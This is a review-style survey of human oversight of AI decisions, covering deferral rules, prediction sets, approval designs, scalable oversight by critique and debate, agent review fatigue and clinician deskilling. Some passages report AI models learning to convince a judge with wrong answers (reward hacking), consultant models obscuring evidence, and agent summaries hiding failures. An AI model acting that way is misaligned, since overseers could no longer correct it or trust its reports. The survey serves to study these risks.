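Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the rule that an AI should pass on cases it is unsure about ignores who receives them. They imagined an AI that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes every suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the AI should answer despite its doubts. They proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the AI to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the person's errors on the cases she receives.

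Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all errors count equally. For a case with features $x$, the AI should pass it on when

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag's rule defers to the person when, given what the AI can observe, the probability that the person is right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer. To learn this rule in practice, they add "defer" to the list of possible answers and reward it in training on the cases that the person got right. They recommend training the AI and the deferral rule together, so that an AI of limited power can concentrate on the cases that people get wrong.

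Here is an example with three kinds of scan:

| Scans | AI right | Radiologist right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of fatty tissue | 96% | 92% | AI |
| 200 of dense tissue | 80% | 88% | Radiologist |
| 100 after surgery | 70% | 60% | AI |

Of 1,000 scans, the AI alone reads 902 correctly and the radiologist alone 880. If the AI passes her every scan on which its confidence is below 85%, she reads both the dense and the post-surgery scans, and the total rises to 908. The optimal rule sends her only the dense scans, which raises the total to 918. She then reads a fifth of the scans, and nobody checks the other 800, on which the AI makes 58 errors.

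The rule needs accurate figures for the radiologist's column, which a clinic can get only by having her read many scans whose true diagnosis it knows. Once the system is running, the clinic learns how she does only on the cases she receives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a setting where the true answer also becomes known only for cases that an expert has reviewed, and these first wait in a queue because experts are scarce. The AI could then be wrong about a kind of case that it always keeps without anyone finding out.

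Her accuracy also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating human accuracy as constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms and specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In the example, if her accuracy on dense tissue fell from 88% to 78%, the AI should keep those scans. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. It outperformed ordinary deferral on three tasks, but only with simulated experts.

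Deferral may itself change how people decide. A radiologist who receives only difficult scans no longer sees the easy ones that remind her what normal tissue looks like, and cancer may be far more common among her scans than in ordinary screening. Her record in ordinary screening is then a poor guide to her accuracy on these scans. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make deferred decisions as they would without any AI. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using an AI that gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the second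 group saw this message.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the disease was absent, although they had ticked a box saying that it didn't mean this. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. Practice might therefore help, but the comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used such a tool also differed in age and profession. A real system would do worse at choosing which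 predictions to withhold, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong ones.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people did significantly better on a wildlife conservation task when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction.

Dividing decisions is harder when the person knows things that the AI can't observe. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time about a group of patients who look identical to it. The doctor is right 95% of the time about the half she has treated for years and 45% of the time about the others. Because her average is only 70%, the deferral rule assigns every case to the AI, and 75% of the decisions are right. Sending her only the patients she knows would raise this to 85%, but the AI can't tell which they are. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the deferral rule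 must be accurate enough to identify where each party is better, and that this can become impossible when the person relies on information the AI can't observe.

Deferral also wastes information when the human and the AI each have part of the answer, as *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) argues. If a patient's vital signs narrow four diagnoses to two, and what she tells the doctor narrows them to a different pair, combining the two sources may identify the disease. An AI that sees only the vital signs and a doctor who uses only the conversation would each be right half the time, and so would any rule for choosing between them.

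### Shortlists

An AI can instead give the person a *prediction set*, a shortlist of possible answers. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, however accurate the AI is.

For example, the cut-off for the shortlist can be set using 19 past patients whose diagnoses are known. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, so it is near 0 if the AI was confidently right and near 1 if the AI was badly wrong. The scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage with $m$ past cases, the cut-off is the score at position $(m+1) \times 0.9$, rounded up, which is position 18 here. If that score is 0.85, the shortlist for a new patient contains every diagnosis whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis that the AI considers at least 15% likely.

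| Diagnosis | AI's probability | In the 90% set? | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Heart failure | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Chronic lung disease | 12% | No | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | No | Yes |

For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 19th score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%, so the doctor receives all four diagnoses. Greater certainty of including the correct answer requires larger sets (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025).

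The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble past ones, and it holds only on average. With 19 past cases, sets built for 90% coverage could easily achieve 80% in practice. With 1,000, coverage would usually be within two points of the target. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each disease separately. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. The sets could include the correct diagnosis for 880 of the other 950 patients but only 20 of these 50, and coverage would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models an expert who always recognises the correct diagnosis if it is in the set. Her accuracy on each disease equals the coverage for that disease, so she would miss 30 of the 50 rare cases.

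In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed that the person should have to choose from the AI's set of possible answers, so that she doesn't need to judge when to trust the AI. A smaller set is easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the correct answer, so the designer has to balance the two risks. For example, if the set contains the correct answer 98% of the time and she then picks it 85% of the time, she is right in about 83% of cases. If a smaller set contains it 90% of the time but she then picks it 95% of the time, she is right in about 86%. Straitouri and colleagues estimated that the best set size could cut people's errors by around 80%, but they had to assume how people would choose from a shortlist.

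In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) replaced this assumption with data from 2,751 people, who labelled pictures of everyday things 194,407 times. Some people could choose only from the prediction set, while others could choose any label. People were more accurate when they had to stay within the set. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people who could choose any label found the right one outside the set less often than they missed the right one inside it. In some of those misses, people may have chosen a wrong label that was also in the set, which the restriction would not prevent, so the direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

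*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the method to several people, using the set to choose which of them to consult.

Restricting doctors to the AI's set of answers would be difficult to accept in medicine. If the set omits the patient's disease, the doctor must give a wrong answer even if she recognises the disease. Straitouri and colleagues agree that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances, but then the doctor again has to judge when the AI is wrong. The experiment tested ordinary people on pictures, and a specialist may have better reasons to choose an answer outside the set. A hospital could let her do so if she records why, and then count how often she was right.

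### Approval, veto and supervision

Some AI systems can take actions as well as give answers, and a person can control those actions by approval or by veto. Suppose a system drafts medication orders for a hospital ward. Under approval, no order goes ahead until a doctor agrees to it. Under veto, each order goes ahead after a delay unless she objects. If an emergency calls her away for an hour, patients have to wait under approval, while wrong orders can go through under veto. The better choice depends on whether the waiting or the wrong orders would do more harm.

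Both designs can catch a bad order that looks wrong to someone who knows the patient, but neither can catch the AI's failure to draft an order that it should have. Careful review also takes a lot of time. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 200 orders a day and catches one of the two that are harmful, she works for 100 minutes to stop one harmful order. She might therefore start approving orders without reading them. Deciding whether to approve is even harder when an AI agent proposes actions that she could not have worked out herself.

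A supervisor watches the system and can stop it, but does not review each action. Suppose an AI adjusts the sedation of six intensive-care patients while a nurse checks each one every ten minutes. If an overdose becomes dangerous after four minutes, and she needs one minute to recognise it and stop the drip, she has to arrive within the first three minutes, which will happen only 30% of the time.

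Alarms can direct the nurse to the right patient sooner. Gonzalez and colleagues report that well-designed alerts improve the detection of hazards, but that poorly designed ones cause complacency or *alert fatigue*, in which people stop responding because most alarms are false. They suggest leaving routine monitoring to the AI and ambiguous situations to people. The nurse then depends on the AI to detect its own failures, so a separate device should measure the patient's breathing.

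### What an overseer needs

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but putting a person beside a system does not make her effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs four things:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she can learn the relevant facts about the system and the situation.
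- *Self-control*: she can decide and act on her own judgment, without fatigue or pressure taking over.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what the role is for.

The single radiologist in the Swedish screening procedure has causal power, because she can recall a woman whose scan has a low score. She has good access to the facts, since she sees the whole image and can check it without knowing how the software reached its score. Her self-control is less certain, because she reads long runs of low-risk scans, almost all of them normal, and each score suggests that the scan is normal. A clinic could help by shortening her sessions, but it could also weaken her intentions by rewarding her for speed or a low recall rate.

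The nurse may be attentive and well-intentioned, but she lacks the causal power to prevent harm in the 70% of overdoses that become dangerous before she can act. Neither more training nor a clearer explanation of the AI's dosing would help. The hospital could instead limit how fast the pump can raise the dose, so that an overdose takes at least eleven minutes to become dangerous. Her ten-minute rounds would then bring her to every patient in time to act, though she would still have to recognise the overdose.

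## Checking work the human could not do alone

A radiologist usually rejects a wrong label because she has read the scan and seen something different, so her catch rate comes from her own ability to do the task. A family doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plan for a rare cancer has no plan of her own to compare it with, so she may miss all but the obvious errors. By the joint error formula, a reviewer with a catch rate near zero can hardly improve decisions, but she can still make them worse by overruling right answers.

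Speed causes the same problem even when the reviewer is competent. Suppose an AI writes 2,000 discharge summaries a week and a doctor has time to read 100 of them. If she catches 80% of the errors in the ones she reads, she catches only 4% of the errors overall.

Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Most proposed methods give the person help from another AI or break the work into pieces she can check.

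### When checking is easier than doing

A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but if she writes it in a formal language, a program can check every step in minutes. A reviewer who could never have found the proof can rely on that check. The reviewer still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one she wanted proved.

Code with automated tests is also fairly easy to check, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers still tend to assume code is correct once it passes its tests.

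There is no comparable check for strategic advice. If an AI advises a hospital board to close one of its two maternity wards, the board can see how the next ten years go with the ward closed or with it open, but not both. A long research report falls in between. A reader can look up any citation in a few minutes, but she needs to know the field nearly as well as the author should to judge whether the report omits important studies.

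*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses when a person can verify a model's answer without seeing how the model reached it. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the doctor makes a mistake in 10% of her checks, which in the worst case also lets the claim through. A false claim then survives one check with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 28%, and five independent checks with probability $0.28^5$, or about 0.2%. Nobody knows either rate for the advice about the maternity ward, and five questions that share one mistaken assumption provide little more assurance than one.

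### Sandwiching tests

Researchers can test a method of oversight only on tasks where somebody knows the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model knows more than a non-expert but an expert can still judge the result. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model sits between the two groups. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the procedure. Non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, without help from experts. Researchers then measure the gap between their results and those achieved under expert supervision, with a smaller gap indicating a better method.

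Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022. People who discussed difficult questions with a language model scored higher than either the model or people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. People may have sent more messages about harder questions. The finding could also mean that many participants succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't, which requires no skill at finding the model's errors. This strategy works less well as models improve, because there are fewer questions where the person knows something the model doesn't.

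The researchers then asked questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these unaided. Each of 192 people answered four questions, each with two options, then discussed them with a model and answered again.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

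In one study, people who saw a model's answers did worse than if they had simply accepted them. Half of these people also read the model's arguments for both options, which made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Both studies used models from 2023, and better models would make fewer errors for people to find.

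### Critiques

A second AI can read the first one's answer and critique it. The human reviewer then has a specific objection to check, which is often easier than finding the fault herself. For example, the second AI might say that a program for calculating drug doses fails if a patient's weight is missing. The reviewer can test this by running the program with the weight left out.

William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Critic models also sometimes invent faults. If a reviewer believes these, her false override rate rises along with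 her catch rate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. In each of five pairings, the stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and the weaker model judged whether the solutions were right. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three pairings, where the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as without the critic.

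In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Every judge was also an AI, so the result gives only indirect evidence about people.

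### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do then picks an answer. The method assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

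In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text the questions were about, because the debaters could quote from it. They also found that a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with it more often. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI models as judges and found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gains came from revealing hidden evidence. A radiologist who can already see the whole scan might therefore gain less from a debate about it.

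*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested debate on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides of pairs of opposing claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and the participants judged the claims. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

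| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Individual people gained less from debate than the raw increase suggests. A group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% if everybody answered at random the second time, so debate added only about eight points to that. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than after consultancy, but with about 100 people per experiment, that gap could be chance. The weighted vote did better, although letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help. Among the AI judges, Gemma's fall was significant and Claude Sonnet 4's was not.

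Debate can also supply the feedback that trains a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Over time, the solutions became better at convincing the judge but less often correct. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Rewards based on the true answers gave 77.3%. But when the critic could write at any length, it won almost every debate by writing more. The researchers had to cap it at 150 words, which also limits how well it can explain a real mistake.

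### Splitting the work into checkable parts

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone.

The researchers let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and gave people the other 280. People did better than the AI on these, and better still when they saw its search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. This help raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made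 people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Showing people one argument for each verdict, a version of debate, had no clear effect in either case.

When several people voted on each of the 280 sentences with the quotations in front of them, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. But the reported percentages imply that about 125 of its roughly 170 errors were in verdicts the AI was confident about, which no person saw. The quotations also stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

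*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI advisers that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. For example, a dispute over whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or a scar might come down to whether the patient had surgery before or after the scan, which a clerk could check in the records.

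Splitting work into parts that a person can check helps less when there are many parts. Suppose a research report makes 200 factual claims, and after checking, each still has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Even if every claim is true, the conclusion could still be false because the report left something out.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

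An AI helper can raise the catch rate only by finding errors that the reviewer would have missed. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and a reviewer working alone catches 40 of them. In separate tests, each of two helpers catches 50 of the 100.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 40 | 60 |
| With a helper that catches half of the rest | 70 | 30 |
| With a helper that has the AI's blind spots | 50 | 50 |

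The helper in the middle row finds 20 errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway and 30 that she wouldn't. The helper in the bottom row finds the same 40 obvious errors that she does but only 10 others, because it tends to accept the AI's more plausible mistakes. Its score in a separate test doesn't show this.

False alarms can cancel the gain even from the better helper. If it also flags 150 of the AI's right answers as wrong, and the reviewer accepts one in five of those flags, she rejects 30 right answers and loses everything she gained.

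Language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. As models improve, their errors may therefore become harder for people to find, and AI helpers may become less independent.

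*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is only approximate.

Using several AI judges is safer if they are different models. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and gave some of them false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, they abandoned right answers in 11.1% of cases and wrong ones in 27.8%. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy.

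A helper can also persuade a person to accept a wrong answer. In consultancy experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers had told the consultant which answer to defend, so the experiments show that a persuasive adviser can mislead a judge, but not how often an ordinary model would. Training may make models more misleading even without such instructions. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues which found that training on human approval can produce answers that are convincing but wrong.

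### Agents that work faster than people can read

AI agents make review harder because they produce a stream of actions as well as answers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting.

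By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 earlier pull requests there were now 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, so AI was mostly reviewing AI's work and might miss the same errors that the AI author had missed.

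The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that the code was just as good. Many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. If fewer people read the code, they may also find fewer reasons to reverse it.

Other agents ask for permission as they work. A developer may receive hundreds of requests in a session and start approving them without reading, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have described it as a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and computer files, and found that user review was a factor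 in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. People chose to make these reports, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and 10 are harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 500 gets tired and stops only 2 harmful ones. If a filter sends her the 50 riskiest actions, which include 8 of the harmful ones, she may be alert enough to stop 6. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people.

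Long chains of action are also hard to check because a step can look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know about an earlier mistake. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to tidy its patient database. The agent wrongly decides that two women with the same name and birthday are one patient, merges their records, and asks permission to delete the supposed duplicate. A reviewer who sees only this last request will probably approve it. She could read the full log, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these logs are long, dense and scattered across different parts of the system. The agent's own summary may also hide a failure.

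They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give later users even less reason to look closely. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. But the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests out of habit or under time pressure, so their approvals would be poor evidence that the agent had acted well.

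Mitchell and colleagues question whether users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a person using a search engine judges the documents it returns, while a person using an agent authorises steps in a plan already under way. They also expect long use of agents to weaken the skills reviewers need.

### Replacing review of every step

A more practical reply is that people don't have to review every step. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes letting low-risk actions go ahead, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together.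 In the database example, the reviewer would then see the merge and the deletion side by side.

People may need to learn to check only part of an AI's work. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded tests started by regrading every test themselves. They later decided it was more realistic to check a subset, such as tests with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

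Auditing a random sample of cases can show whether it is safe to skip review altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about $3/q$ audits without an error, where $q$ is the highest acceptable error rate, so an acceptable rate of 1% requires 300 clean audits. This formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 40% of them, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is probably below $3/(0.4 \times 300)$, or 2.5%. Sampling therefore helps much more when there is too much work to check than when the AI knows more than its auditor, although she can spend far longer on each sampled case or ask a specialist to help.

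Sampling also tends to find errors after the agent has acted, so it works best when people can undo the damage. Developers can save a copy of their files before an agent starts and restore it if something goes wrong. A hospital can do the same with an appointment list, but it can't take back a letter telling the wrong woman that she has cancer. The hospital could let the agent revise the list freely but require a person to approve every letter that gives a cancer diagnosis. If there are only ten a day, the reviewer has time to check each one against the patient's biopsy report.

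## How joint reliability changes over time

Suppose that in March a clinic audits the mammogram reports its radiologists write with the help of an AI, and finds that 96% are right. By December the clinic may have different patients and a new version of the AI, and its radiologists will have worked with AI for nine more months. The 96% measures how reliable the radiologists and the AI were together in March, and it may not hold in December.

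In the joint error formula, new cases and new software change the AI's error rate, $e$, while learning, inattention and lost skill change the radiologists' catch rate, $c$, and false override rate, $w$. A software update can also lower $c$ by moving the AI's errors to unfamiliar places, even if the radiologists are as skilled and careful as before.

### When the cases change

Results can get worse because the mix of patients changes, even if doctors work as well as before. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients. If the share of older patients fell from 55% to 40%, the overall detection rate would fall from about 26% to 23%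 with no change in the doctors or their equipment.

A hospital that keeps separate results for each group can correct for a shift like this by reweighting those results, but it can't correct for types of cases missing from its records.

### A trial with a failing AI

An AI can also start to fail without warning, for example because of a technical fault, bad input data or a cyberattack. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.

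The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to get worse from block to block. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

| Block | AI's errors in ten sounds | AI accuracy | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 false alarm | 90% | 81.5% |
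| 2 | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | 60% | above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | 50% | above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 0% | 58.3%, below unaided accuracy |

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The accuracy of their first answers, made without the AI, did not change significantly across the blocks, so the later sounds were no harder. The physicians would have done better by always following the AI in block 1 and by working without it in blocks 2 to 4.

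The AI was wrong about every sound in block 4, so final accuracy there is also the share of AI errors that participants caught. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6%, and those who judged the sound before seeing the answer caught 52.1%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and judging first made no significant difference over the whole experiment.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline, 10 from the group that saw the AI first and 8 from the group that judged first. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own initial answers had dropped by block 3, but trust in the AI did not drop until block 4. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted a system with an advertised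 accuracy of 96%.

The paper also lists reasons for caution. The physicians worked in a quiet room on a single task, without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Block 4 combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, and their effects cannot be separated. The sample was small, and more than a third of the physicians had not finished training, although experience did not affect the results. A real malfunction may be subtler and would probably be harder to notice on a busy ward.

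### Rare errors and complacency

The physicians in the trial had used their AI on less than an hour of recordings. Long use of a good system also leads to *complacency*, where people check less because the system has usually been right. Parasuraman and Riley described over-reliance as a misuse of automation that can lead to monitoring failures, and listed the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey to support the point that malfunctions are especially hard to detect in a system that has performed flawlessly.

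A better AI also gives its reviewer less practice at catching errors. A radiologist who reviews 10,000 AI labels a year encounters about four errors every working day if 10% of the labels are wrong, but only ten a year if 0.1% are. She may also overlook a larger share of those ten. In visual search experiments, such as those by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Expecting help may have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support.

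A better AI can improve decisions even if it makes the reviewer complacent. Suppose there are no false overrides, the old AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors. Then 4% of final decisions are wrong. If the new AI is wrong in only 3% of cases, decisions improve even if she stops checking altogether. If it is wrong in 5%, she must catch more than a fifth of its errors for decisions to improve. In general, complacency can make decisions worse only if the new AI's error rate exceeds the old rate of wrong final decisions, $e(1-c)$, so a small improvement in the AI is riskier than a large one. But a reviewer who has stopped checking offers no protection if the new AI breaks down.

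Breakdowns are hardest to notice when the AI raises no alert. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) uses the term *AI omission trust* for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. Some reassurance is justified. If 1,000 of 100,000 chest X-rays show a nodule and the AI detects 95% of them, only 50 of the scans it clears contain one. If a fault lowers the detection rate to 60%, that number rises to 400, but the radiologist still sees "no findings" on almost every scan.

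Karraz and Shahin argue that incident records of the resulting harm show only that a doctor missed a diagnosis and don't mention the AI. They have not tested this hypothesis. They also argue that asking for an independent judgment can't help, because nobody asks for one when the AI flags nothing. That is true if a clinic asks only on flagged scans, but it could ask on every scan.

People may not notice that they have become less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI. Some did this deliberately to save effort, while others realised it only later. One said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". A more accurate AI makes fewer such errors, so its users get fewer reminders to check.

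### Whether doctors lose skill

Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can leave people less able to step in when it fails. If the controls of an automated plant fail, the operator needs manual skill to take over and understanding to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", as Bainbridge concludes in a passage quoted in *AI and the ironies of automation*.

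The Polish colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence of such a loss in medicine. In late 2021, its four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps, as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

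| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

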